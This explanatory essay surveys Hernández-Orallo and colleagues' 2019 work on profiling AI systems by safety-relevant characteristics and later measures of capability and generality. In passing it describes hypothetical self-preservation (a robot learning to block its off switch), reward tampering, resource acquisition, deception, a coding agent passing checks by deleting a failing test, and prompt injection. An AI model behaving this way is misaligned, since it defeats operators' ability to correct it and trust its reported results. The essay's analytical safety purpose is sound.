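# Profiling AI systems by safety-relevant characteristics rather than by technique

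## Why the 2019 paper looked beyond particular techniques

Safety-relevant characteristics are properties of an AI system, or of its links with its surroundings, that causally affect how safe it is. Examples include whether an operator can stop the system in the middle of a task and whether it runs for months without a reset. A profile records the values of several such characteristics for one system in one deployment. Safety researchers more often start from a technique, the method used to build or train a system, and ask what can go wrong with systems made that way. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) lists characteristics that apply whatever the technique.

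According to its conclusion, the 2019 paper does not consider performance, autonomy and generality in full. Those traits became prominent only in later work, so it is a mistake to summarise the paper, as people often do, as a proposal to describe systems by their autonomy, generality and capability.

### Techniques and safety problems

In supervised learning, the easier technique to picture, developers collect examples labeled with the right answer, such as thousands of skin photographs, each with a diagnosis. They then adjust the system's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the labels. After that, the system can label new photographs.

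In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated building, without being given the correct actions. It receives a number, called the reward, that depends on what happens, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Because each action changes the situation the agent faces next, training shapes whole sequences of actions rather than single answers, as in supervised learning.

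A safety problem is a way a system can do harm or escape correction, described generally enough that many systems might share it. A standard example is interruptibility, which concerns whether a person can halt a system while it runs and whether anything in the system works against the halt. Suppose a cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning earns a point for every room it cleans, and an operator sometimes switches it off halfway through the floor. Runs that end early earn fewer points. If the robot can make a switch-off less likely, for example by parking against the door of the room with the switch, then runs that include this action earn more on average, and training strengthens it. This difference in points is enough to teach the robot to resist, without anyone programming it to or the robot fearing being off.

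Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) studied the problem in much this form in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a suite of small reinforcement learning environments that each pose one safety problem. One of these problems is safe interruptibility. Interruptibility is still a concern. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, and interruptibility is the eighth of its principles.

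The derivation for the robot does not apply to the skin classifier, which handles each photograph separately and has no future reward that depends on its staying switched on. Halting the classifier can still do harm, because a clinic that relies on it may have no fallback. This fault calls for a backup at the clinic rather than a change to a reward. Both faults fall under "what happens when someone interrupts the system", but a researcher who had studied only the robot would know little about the clinic's problem.

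### Valencia, Cambridge and the grant

The paper grew out of a link between two universities. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure natural and artificial intelligence, was at the Universitat Politècnica de València and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), a research centre in Cambridge. He had spent the 2017–2018 academic year at LCFI on sabbatical, according to its profile page *José Hernández-Orallo*, and is now its Director of Research. Fernando Martínez-Plumed was his colleague in Valencia. Shahar Avin worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at both Cambridge centres.

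The paper appeared at SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety held in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The workshop had 22 papers, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh were two of the five editors of the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, so they were publishing in a forum they had helped to set up. The paper is a survey and a proposal, with no experiment.

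The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, provided part of the funding, and the paper acknowledges its support for Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The institute's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023) describes a project with Hernández-Orallo as primary investigator, for which the institute recommended $220,000. The project's premise is that benefits and risks "materialise very differently" under different paradigms. "Paradigm" is a looser word than "technique" and covers general ways of conceiving an AI system as well as ways of training one. The project's list of paradigms includes reinforcement learning, learning by demonstration, oracles (systems that only answer questions) and designs that imitate the brain.

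Generality was the project's main theme. On its page of the same title, CSER asks whether a versatile assistant that takes on more and more household tasks brings risks that a machine translation system does not, and whether developers can give up some breadth for safety. The 2019 paper examined the other half of the project's premise, that how a system works affects what can go wrong with it.

### The complaint

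Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start by observing that safety researchers usually analyse a problem together with one particular technique, and they give the example of interruptibility under reinforcement learning (RL). In their conclusion they quote Dario Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 had focused a research agenda on "either RL agents or supervised learning systems" and supposed that "similar issues are likely to arise for other kinds of AI systems". That may well be right, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object that researchers were relying on it without checking, problem by problem, where it holds.

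The 2019 paper was concerned with a specific set of assumptions, which it describes as the dominant setting, rather than with reinforcement learning as a whole. In this setting, time is discrete, so the world waits for the agent's move, as in chess. Training comes before testing. The system learns by gradients, making small adjustments to its parameters in whichever direction improves the score. It also has a utility function, a quantity it has to maximize.

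Whether an environment runs in discrete or continuous time is one characteristic that might matter for safety. In a turn-based environment, an agent cannot gain anything by choosing when to act. In continuous time, according to the paper, it may manipulate timing to collect higher reward without performing better. For instance, if the score is average reward per second, an agent with a lucky start might do best to slow down to preserve its average. A turn-based test cannot reveal this failure because the agent has no way to exploit timing.

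The 2019 paper aimed to show researchers gaps in the field by describing the safety effects of characteristics and paradigms that few people were studying. It also aimed to show developers that ordinary design choices affect safety and that some choices remove or reduce a risk. For example, developers can choose whether a digital assistant keeps learning after release. Continued learning lets the assistant adapt to its user, but it also makes the system in use somewhat different from the one the developer tested. The paper does not recommend forbidding continued learning, since that would make many applications impossible, but it aims to make developers aware that they have a choice.

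They offered this classification of systems as a complement to existing lists of safety problems. In 2018, for example, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini had sorted problems into specification (does the system's behaviour match what its operator intends?), robustness (does it stay within safe limits when something disturbs it?) and assurance (can people understand and control it while it runs?). Using both classifications, a researcher can ask whether a given problem arises in each kind of system, and whether it takes the same form.

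### Would the assumptions last?

Gauthier (2018) had already put the worry more bluntly. *Conceptual issues in AI safety* questioned whether technical work on near-future systems would be of any use for the far more capable ones that concern people most. Gauthier compared the situation to New York in the 1890s, when manure from over a hundred thousand working horses was a serious public health problem. A sensible planner would have worked on removing it. Cars then replaced the manure problem with exhaust fumes, which nobody in the age of horses could have planned for. Collisions remained a danger, but Gauthier argued that the remedies did not carry over, since airbags and stop lights look nothing like the measures that protected people from runaway horses.

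He listed nine assumptions of current machine learning that might become obsolete. He guessed that most would do so within decades, but acknowledged that this was an intuition.

Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, DeepMind researchers who had both worked on the gridworlds, went through the list in a discussion session they ran at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in London in 2018. They rated each assumption from 1 to 10 on how heavily safety work based on machine learning relies on it and on how likely it is to hold for general AI. Their ratings were as follows.

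| Assumption | Krakovna and Leike's view |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Strong reliance; they would be very surprised if general AI did not fit the framework |
| Discrete action spaces (the agent picks from a list of separate actions) | Strong reliance, without a strong expectation that it will hold; they thought researchers would find good ways to cut continuous actions into discrete ones |
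| Separate training and testing; Markov decision processes (the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice); an environment whose rules stay constant | Useful for prototypes, and not hard to generalise from |
| Gradient-based learning; parametric models | Much safety work concerns the design of good objectives and does not depend on these |
| Distinct tasks or objectives | They differed over how far the field relies on this, probably because they read the phrase differently |
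| Probabilistic inference | They were not sure what the alternative would be |
| A clean boundary between agent and environment (an addition from the audience) | Heavy reliance; moderately likely to hold |

Of the listed assumptions that Krakovna and Leike thought the field relied on strongly, they strongly expected all to hold except discrete action spaces. A participant gave a general reason for confidence, which was that if there are many routes to general AI, the ones with the most money and effort behind them are the most likely to get there. Krakovna and Leike cautioned that the ratings were quick and intuitive.

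They also responded to the horse analogy. An engineer of the carriage era could have invented brakes, seat belts or stop lights to deal with carriage accidents, and all of these would have worked for cars. Imagining extremely fast horses might even have suggested roads closed to pedestrians. They acknowledged that some worries would have been unfounded, such as the fear that high speed itself damages the body, but thought planning ahead was worth it. Both sides used stop lights as an example, which suggests that the analogy won't settle the argument.

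Krakovna and Leike defined "reinforcement learning" broadly, as any arrangement in which an agent interacts with an environment and gets some sort of reward signal, and they included evolutionary methods. General AI will probably fit this definition. The agent that games the clock fits it too, but a turn-based test still wouldn't detect it. Reinforcement learning could therefore remain in use permanently even if results from its simplest setting don't carry over.

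The real disagreement is over how hard it is to move beyond the simplified settings. Krakovna and Leike expected little difficulty, while the 2019 paper called for research to establish, technique by technique, whether the problems stay the same. Neither side had much evidence. The 2019 paper cites this discussion, alongside Gauthier's essay, as a sign of growing concern about narrowness, which is a little odd because the two people who led the discussion came away mostly unworried.

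### Testing the complaint on the literature

The complaint is that safety research concentrates on a few techniques and that its results may not hold for others. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, now joined by Jess Whittlestone, tested the first claim in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, a paper for the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They first divided the vague term "paradigm" into techniques, which are methods of building or training systems, and artefacts, which are the kinds of system that result. On that division, reinforcement learning would count as a technique and an oracle as an artefact. The two vary independently, since engineers could build an oracle by several methods.

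The distinction matters because a safety problem may come from a system's technique or from its other characteristics. If an oracle is dangerous because its answers sway the person who reads them, it remains dangerous when engineers switch to another training method. The robot resisted the off switch because of how reward accumulates, so a different method might remove that resistance. If a paper's only description of its subject is "we study interruptibility in reinforcement learning agents", readers can't tell whether the result applies to the learning method or to agents in general.

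The team took research papers and media documents from AITopics, an official AAAI publication, and examined how safety research was distributed across artefacts and techniques. They found it "heavily weighted towards certain research paradigms" and judged that it was not doing enough to prepare for future, more capable kinds of system.

This is decent support for the claim about crowding, though the people who made the complaint also designed the test. It doesn't support the claim about transfer, because a survey of documents only shows where attention goes. To learn whether a result about interruptibility survives a change of technique, someone has to examine the second technique. Crowding isn't necessarily a fault, either. If the best-funded route is the most likely to lead to general AI, as the participant in London argued, then it is sensible for the field to concentrate on it, though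 the field will be badly placed if that route fails. The team's main recommendation, that researchers should state which artefacts and techniques a safety issue applies to, holds either way. Following it adds a sentence or two per paper and doesn't require predicting which technique will succeed.

The favoured technique has changed since then. Most attention now goes to large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then adjust, partly by reinforcement learning. One researcher who still works on other reinforcement learning systems estimates, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that more than 90 per cent of those working on the safety and alignment of general AI focus on language models. The companies that build these models give little attention to alternatives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review,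 lists two papers in its category for paradigms that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that today's advanced systems generally use.

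## The two lists and how to profile a system with them

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues drew up two lists for two purposes. The shorter list is for people who design and evaluate systems, and has ten characteristics that earlier research had already tied to particular dangers. The longer, exploratory list is for researchers deciding what to study next. It gathers properties that could turn out to matter from machine learning, safety engineering and cybernetics (the early study of control and feedback in machines and living things).

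### Ten characteristics with a known link to safety

Four of the ten characteristics are internal to the system. One is interpretability, which is how well people can identify a system's goals, predict its behaviour and understand its internal states. Opaque designs may perform better or take less time to build, but their faults are harder to find. Developers can recover some interpretability by keeping components separate, restricting the range of behaviour, confining the system to concepts people understand, or adding a tool that explains its outputs.

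Persistence is how long a system runs without a reset. During a year-long run, parts can fail, conditions can diverge from those in training, and behaviour can drift from the specification. The system also has time to complete a long strategy that its operator overlooks. Frequent resets would limit these risks, but the system would then miss patterns that emerge only over a long run.

A self-model is a system's representation of itself within its picture of the world. A warehouse robot with a self-model can predict what would happen if it had a longer arm or a different goal, so its plans can include changes to itself. The self-model can also be wrong. If it shows the arm as shorter than it is, the robot will hit shelves it predicted it would miss.

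A disposition to self-modify goes further, because the system actually changes its subgoals, behaviour or capabilities as a means to its overall goal. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think this disposition may arise in any long-term planner whose environment is open enough, even if no designer intended it. The operator is then trying to prevent changes that the system is working towards.

Another four characteristics concern how the environment can affect the system. One is adaptation through feedback, which many systems need to learn anything useful, but feedback can also occur in ways nobody planned. For example, if a behaviour happens to give a program more computing power, and the extra power raises its score, training strengthens that behaviour and the program learns to acquire resources.

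A system with access to its own code or reward can raise its score without doing the task. The cleaning robot that earns a point per room could add points directly if it were able to write to the counter. With access to its input and output channels, it could instead cover its camera so that every room looks clean. A system that alters its motors or other actuators can also become more powerful than its designers expected. Its behaviour and its channels then change each other, which makes the system hard to predict.

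Operator intervention is the ability of a person to halt, modify or redirect the system while it runs. A stop button isn't enough, because the system also needs a safe state to halt in. For example, a driverless car that simply stops in the fast lane when someone presses the button lacks such a state. The system's goals should also support the operator's intervention, or at least not conflict with it.

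The last two characteristics concern the system's effect on its environment. Embodiment means having actuators that can cause physical harm, such as a robotic hand or control of a car's steering. The machine's weight and strength are only a rough guide to the damage it can do, because it may use nearby objects as tools.

People may also rely on a system to prevent harm, such as a controller for traffic lights or an energy grid. As with the clinic that depends on its skin classifier, harm results if the system fails or stops, unless there is a fail-safe and spare capacity to take over. A developer can't tell whether a system has this characteristic by inspecting it, because the same forecasting program might schedule a hospital's oxygen supply or a greenhouse's watering.

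### The exploratory list

The exploratory list has eight headings: interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. Under interaction, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort systems into four classes by whether anything passes in or out.

| Class | Inputs | Outputs | Example of a remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINO | No | No | A simulation of artificial life evolves a descendant that breaks out or feels pain |
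| NIWO | No | Yes | A prime number generator gives wrong answers, or an automated philosopher produces convincing arguments for suicide |
| WINO | Yes | No | A system that watches television learns that its own surroundings are artificial and seeks access to the outside world |
| WIWO | Yes | Yes | This class covers most AI systems, with all their usual hazards |

The television example works only if the isolation is imperfect, because a system with no outputs can't act on what it learns. The automated philosopher is a more convincing example, because it only needs someone to read what it writes.

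Almost every real system is WIWO, so they divide that class again by timing. Inputs and outputs may alternate, however much time passes, or the two sides may exchange them at fixed intervals, such as every five milliseconds. In a reactive exchange each side waits for the other to finish, while in a proactive one either side can act at any moment. The turn-based setting common in safety research is alternating, but animals' exchanges are proactive, and robots' probably will be too.

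Computation concerns whether a system is Turing-complete, meaning that someone could use it to compute anything a computer can compute, given enough time and memory. This depends on the relation between inputs and outputs that the system offers, so a simple thermostat doesn't qualify even if its programmer used a Turing-complete language. No general method can determine in advance, for every Turing-complete computation, whether it will finish. A planner might therefore loop forever on a problem while using more and more resources. Developers can limit the computation, but the system will then be unable to do some tasks it could otherwise do.

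Integration covers everything outside a system that the system depends on or is closely connected to. A vehicle that needs a satellite signal may fail when the signal drops. Spreading a system over many machines often makes it more robust, but a swarm of robots is harder to control than one central machine.

Anticipation has five levels, according to what the system can model:

1. A model-free system repeats whatever has worked before. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, scored highly but couldn't foresee that a move would get its player killed.
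2. A system with a model of the world can predict the effects of its actions, for example that it will break something.
3. A system with a model of its body can also predict what its own actuators will do, such as where a heavy robotic arm will swing.
4. A system with social models represents what other agents believe, want and intend. It can avoid upsetting people, and it is also better placed to deceive them.
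5. A system with a model of its own mind knows its abilities and limits. This may bring some degree of self-awareness, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest could in some cases lead to antisocial or suicidal behaviour.

A higher level can make a system safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. For example, the knowledge of people that makes a care robot considerate is also what it would need to manipulate them.

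Supervision means checking and correcting a system's behaviour. A supervisor may indicate only that the system was wrong, or may show it the right answer or the whole procedure, and may do this often or rarely. A system may also receive feedback that nobody planned. For example, a diagnosis assistant that gets no corrections after release may still pick up information from which questions doctors ask and how often.

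Under modification come changes from outside, such as switching the system off, adjusting its parameters, updating its algorithms or limiting its resources. There are also three degrees of self-modification:

1. With no self-modification and no memory, a system treats each input as if it had just started.
2. A partially self-modifying system has a fixed algorithm that changes its data or knowledge, such as learned parameters or rules. Many learning systems are of this kind.
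3. A totally self-modifying system can change any part of its code. Few working systems do this because they become very unstable.

The degree of change can vary over a system's life, since developers usually allow more in training than in deployment. A change made after testing and just before release can make the tests worthless. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite the example of the bots that OpenAI entered in a 2018 tournament of the video game Dota 2.

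Motivation concerns the goals that drive a system. Developers should know whether the goals can change, who may change them and what happens when they conflict. Systems also differ in how far ahead they look, how much weight they give to other agents' interests, and whether they sometimes depart from the goal to explore. One suggestion is to give a system a goal with a maximum it can reach, so that it has a point at which to stop. People can then raise the maximum if all is well.

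Achievement, by contrast, is success at the task as people outside the system define it. These people may disagree, as when the user of a digital assistant wants help and the company selling it wants revenue. Tasks also range from a job done once, to repeated jobs, to a fixed set of jobs, to open-ended work and sequences in which one task depends on another.

### Goal, score and supervision in a maze

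Motivation, achievement and supervision are easy to confuse, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the example of a maze to distinguish them. The system's motivation may be to get out as soon as possible. A competition may measure its achievement by how few cells it revisits. Its supervision may consist of hints that point along the shortest route to the exit.

These can rank the same routes differently. Suppose a robot takes one second to cross a cell and two seconds to turn a corner. A route with 20 cells and 10 corners takes 40 seconds, while one with 30 cells and 2 corners takes 34. The hints favour the shorter 20-cell route, but the robot's goal favours the quicker 30-cell route. The two routes count as equal in the competition because neither crosses a cell twice.

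If the robot doesn't know the maze, the score can also conflict with the goal. A quick look down a side passage may save time on average, but every cell on the way back counts against the robot's score. A robot that loses the competition this way may have pursued its goal perfectly, and more training on the same goal wouldn't help. Its owners may want something different again, which is not necessarily captured by any of the three criteria.

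### One model in two deployments

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't profile a complete system. A current language model is a useful example because developers can deploy the same model in very different ways. The AI company Anthropic describes one of its current models in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Suppose one developer uses the model to build a plain chat assistant with no tools. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to the model is stateless, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation with each request. A beta feature can keep a conversation briefly, but this developer leaves it off.

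Another developer runs the same model in Claude Code, a program for coding agents. The model can then edit files and run any command the developer could run, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic calls this kind of surrounding program a harness: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

The table profiles the two deployments on most of the ten known characteristics and a few exploratory ones. "Poor fit" marks an entry that the categories describe badly.

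| Characteristic | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Same model; short replies to read | Same model; a saved record of its actions, possibly very long |
| Persistence | None between requests | Runs that last days, and notes that outlast them (poor fit) |
| Self-modification | None, and no memory | Partial (poor fit) |
| Access to its own code or reward | None | Can edit its standing instructions (poor fit) |
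| Input and output channels | A conversation | Files, shell, web and outside services |
| Interaction and timing | WIWO, alternating | WIWO, partly reactive and partly proactive (poor fit) |
| Operator intervention | Stop sending requests | One key halts it, but some actions are irreversible |
| Supervision | A person reads each reply | By default, a second model reviews most actions |
| Embodiment | None | None, but it can alter live databases (poor fit) |
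| Relied on to prevent harm | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |

A description by technique would be identical for both columns, because the model is the same. The differences come from the harness and from how people use it. The four input-output classes don't separate the two deployments either, since both are WIWO.

The rows also affect one another. Pressing the escape key stops the coding agent at once, but this allows operator intervention only when someone is there to press it. Anthropic found in testing that the model can work on loosely specified engineering problems for days. It can also coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which take on parts of the job. Cloud sessions continue after the user closes the laptop, and Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run autonomously.

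Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily undo what it did. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them, but these can't reverse a change to a remote database. Reversibility appears only in the exploratory list, as a question about systems that can model the world, and not among the ten known characteristics.

The supervision entry depends on the agent's mode. In manual mode, the agent asks a person before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In Anthropic's current default mode for interactive sessions, a separate model reviews actions instead, which the company warns "does not guarantee safety". Users can switch modes with a keystroke, so a profile of this agent has to state the mode and can go out of date mid-task.

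The split between goal, score and supervision also applies here. A user can give the agent a finishing condition, such as all the tests passing, and Anthropic has a model check after each turn whether the condition holds. An agent could meet the written condition by deleting a failing test, which might also satisfy the checker but would leave the user with broken software.

Self-modification is the most instructive of the characteristics that fit poorly. The model's parameters stay fixed while the agent works, but the agent writes notes for itself, and Anthropic loads the start of their index into every later session. The notes influence the agent's behaviour but don't guarantee it. The right entry depends on whether the assessor counts the notes as part of the system or its environment. "Partially self-modifying" is the nearest category if they are part of the system, but if they are part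 of the environment, the model has no memory and only reads a file. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had noticed that a system without memory can still be affected by its past because its environment has memory.

The same boundary problem affects persistence, since only the notes and the instructions carry over between sessions. It also affects access to the system's own code, because the agent can edit a file of standing instructions that is neither code nor reward. Timing is mixed: the user can halt the agent at any moment, but a typed correction waits until the current action finishes. The embodiment entry is the most misleading, because "none" is correct for an agent without physical actuators but sounds reassuring even though the program could wipe a company's records.

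Anticipation is not in the table because its levels suit systems designed with separate models of the world, the body and other agents. A language model learns whatever it knows about all three from the same training. The documentation also can't establish the agent's disposition to self-modify. It records what the agent can change, but only tests of its behaviour could show what it tends to change.

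### What the lists leave out

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cover only failures in a system's design, specification or behaviour. They exclude malicious or careless use of a system that works correctly, and they treat the training of operators as external to the system, even though a translation error in a manual can lead to misuse. This is a large omission for a model like Claude Fable 5.2, because the table has no row for the danger of misuse or for safeguards against it. Anthropic warns that people could misuse the model for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons, and it adds safeguards that block or limit help in those areas.

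Prompt injection is one borderline case. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will follow them. The attacker is malicious, but an agent that obeys has also failed, so an assessor could reasonably include prompt injection under input channels.

The lists are not meant to be complete. To keep them finite, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues include only properties that are intrinsically a cause of safety or danger. A system's price, for example, might correlate with its safety but doesn't cause it. The two lists also overlap. Interpretability of goals appears again under motivation, the off switch under modification, and the self-model under anticipation. An assessor who counted worrying entries across both lists would therefore count some faults twice.

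The lists have no weights or scores, and no rule for combining entries into a judgement of the whole system. Suppose the team running the coding agent can make only one change, either limiting each run to an hour or requiring a person to approve every command. Each would improve a different row, and the lists give no way to tell which would reduce the risk more. Adding up points wouldn't solve this even without the overlap, because the effect of one characteristic depends on the others. Persistence matters much less in a system with no outputs than in one with a shell. Later, Hernández-Orallo and others developed numerical measures for a few traits, and some work on risk used graded scales.

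## Measuring capability, generality and agent control

Most entries in the 2019 lists sort systems into kinds, such as those with and without a memory. Performance, autonomy and generality, the three traits that the paper only partly covered, come in degrees. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues noted that researchers still needed to examine how the kind and degree of a system's intelligence affect safety.

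Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) addressed part of this gap in a short position paper, *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*. They argued that talk of a system's "level" of intelligence conflates three quantities that may affect risk differently: capability, generality and control. Capability and generality correspond roughly to two of the missing traits. The paper does not include autonomy, which later work on risk graded in levels. It adds control, meaning how predictable and deliberate an agent's path is, rather than human control over the agent.

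### Capability as an area

If a test has infinitely many puzzles and an agent with limited memory and time can solve only finitely many, its success rate is zero however good it is. To avoid this, Burden and Hernández-Orallo adapt a method from item response theory, which psychologists use to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of each question. They plot the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty, call the result the agent characteristic curve, and measure capability as the area under it. Adding puzzles too hard for the agent only extends the curve at zero, which adds no area.

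The paper's one plotted example uses older data on an agent trained by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent's mean success is 0.28 and its capability is 3.32. Mean success is the share of test tasks the agent solved, so it depends on how many hard tasks the testers included. Capability is measured in units of difficulty, so the number means little to anyone who doesn't know the difficulty scale. An agent that solved every task up to difficulty 3.32 and none beyond it would have the same capability.

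The area also doesn't show where an agent's successes lie. Take five levels of difficulty, each one unit wide, and two invented agents.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Patchy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 3 |

The steady agent scores 90 per cent if testers put nine tenths of the tasks at levels 1 to 3, and 10 per cent if they put nine tenths at levels 4 and 5. Its capability is 3 on both tests, because its success rate at each level hasn't changed. The patchy agent's capability is less certain, because its curve hasn't reached zero by level 5. If the testers added a sixth level and it again succeeded 60 per cent of the time, its capability would rise to 3.6.

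### Two meanings of generality

Burden and Hernández-Orallo use "generality" to mean the steepness of the characteristic curve, whereas most writers use it to mean the breadth of tasks a system handles. The steady agent is more general in their sense because its success rate drops from 100 per cent to zero in one step, while the patchy agent's doesn't drop at all. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that this can seem backwards, since a gentle decline sounds more versatile. The comparison makes sense between agents with similar areas under their curves, where a sharper fall has to start later.

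This kind of generality is useful for safety because it gives an operator a difficulty limit within which the agent is reliable. The steady agent is reliable on any task up to level 3, whereas the patchy agent fails four in ten of even the easiest tasks. But at the same capability, a more general agent does worse on hard tasks, which Burden and Hernández-Orallo note may be the more dangerous ones.

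They also concede that their measure does not capture performance across very different domains. A chess program that solves every chess problem up to some difficulty, and none beyond it, has a perfectly steep curve on a chess test. If the testers mix in easy translation questions, the program fails them and its curve flattens. Breadth therefore affects the measure only through the choice of tasks, so anyone who reports a system's generality in this sense should also report which tasks the test included.

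*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with the 2019 paper, developed the idea further. In its example, two agents each answer 24 questions, grouped into six tasks, and both get 62.5 per cent right. The first agent has similar scores on all six tasks, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. Sorting the questions by difficulty reverses this. The first agent fails every question in one of four subject areas, however easy, while the second is consistently good on easy questions and falls off sharply on harder ones.

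They also replaced steepness with the reciprocal of the curve's spread, because real curves often zigzag too much to have a usable slope. This measure is highest when the curve is compact, like a single steep fall. In one comparison on letter-series puzzles, a person had lower capability but higher generality than a computer program. On another benchmark, Q-learning agents as a group had about the same capability as people and higher generality. A simple Q-learning agent is not more general than a person in the ordinary sense, so a reader has to know which meaning a writer intends.

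### Agent control and the pits

Burden and Hernández-Orallo give exact definitions for a simple grid world. An agent moves one cell at a time and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some grids contain pits, and an agent that enters a pit can't leave it for the rest of the run. They define these quantities:

- **Difficulty** is 1 minus the success rate of an agent that moves at random. If the random walker reaches the goal in 20 per cent of runs, the grid has difficulty 0.8.
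- **Agent control** in one grid is the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the states the agent visits. An agent's overall control is the average over the grids where it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure rate that the tester chooses.
- **Risk** is the probability of falling into a pit, averaged over all the grids.

Entropy measures how spread out the agent's visits are. On a grid with 16 cells, an agent that visits every cell equally often has the maximum entropy of 4 bits, and so zero control. If it divides its visits equally among only 4 cells, its entropy and control are both 2 bits. Without the condition about success, an agent that walked straight into a pit and stayed there would score high on control.

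They claim that increasing agent control reduces risk. Because the maximum entropy is fixed, control rises only if the agent's visits become less spread out in the grids where it succeeds. They argue that the agent is then less likely to leave the successful path, and so less likely to enter a pit.

This argument covers only a small part of the risk. An agent can't reach the goal from inside a pit, so if it succeeds in at least 95 per cent of runs on a grid, it falls into a pit in at most 5 per cent. In general, the pit risk in the grids that count towards control is already at most δ, so greater control can't reduce it by more than δ. The measure doesn't show how often the agent falls into pits in the remaining grids, where it fails more often and most of the falls may happen.

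Control and risk can even rise together. Let δ be 5 per cent, and suppose an agent faces two equally common grids, one without pits and one with them. On the grid without pits, it always succeeds and has a control of 3 bits. On the grid with pits, it wanders more and has a control of 1 bit. It succeeds there in 96 per cent of runs and falls into a pit in the other 4 per cent. Its overall control is 2 bits and its overall risk is 2 per cent. Now suppose that on the grid with pits it succeeds in only 94 per cent of runs and falls into a pit in 6 per cent. That grid no longer counts towards control, so overall control rises to 3 bits while overall risk rises to 3 per cent. The claim is therefore false as stated, although it might hold if agents were compared on a fixed set of grids.

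Burden and Hernández-Orallo also use "control" for an agent's power over its environment, which they think can increase risk, for example by reducing the freedom of other agents. The entropy measure doesn't capture this power, because an agent could follow a very predictable path and still block other agents by locking doors behind it.

The paper makes an argument and leaves experiments to future work, so its statements about how a random walker or an optimal agent would score are untested expectations. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, later ran experiments in SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life in which an agent has to achieve its goals while avoiding side effects. They examined how common agent metrics relate to those side effects, which are a different danger from falling into a pit.

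### Eighteen scales for language models

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Burden, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 rubrics to describe how much a question demands of whoever answers it. The rubrics apply to tasks such as law questions, whose difficulty a random walker can't measure. Each rubric has a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for branches of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

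For example, a question might ask where a girl will look for her marble after someone has moved it in her absence. That question might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

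They then ran 15 language models on the questions and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale. At each level of a scale, they counted only the questions that made no higher demand on any other scale, so that a failure in chemistry, for example, was less likely to come from a lack of logic. They defined a model's ability as the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, and estimated this level from the area under the curve.

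Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If the testers had repeated each of the hardest questions 500 times, the model's score would have dropped below 40 per cent, but its ability would still have been 4.3. The Q-learning agent's two figures, 0.28 and 3.32, differ for the same reason.

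The 18 curves also show some of the breadth that a single curve can hide, because a model's weaknesses stay visible beside its strengths. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better on logic, mathematics and modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

The scales can also help predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the questions' 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They judged the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The table compares the classifier with a language model they trained to make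 the same predictions from the questions' text. The figures are averages across the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor faced | Classifier using demand levels | Language model using the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

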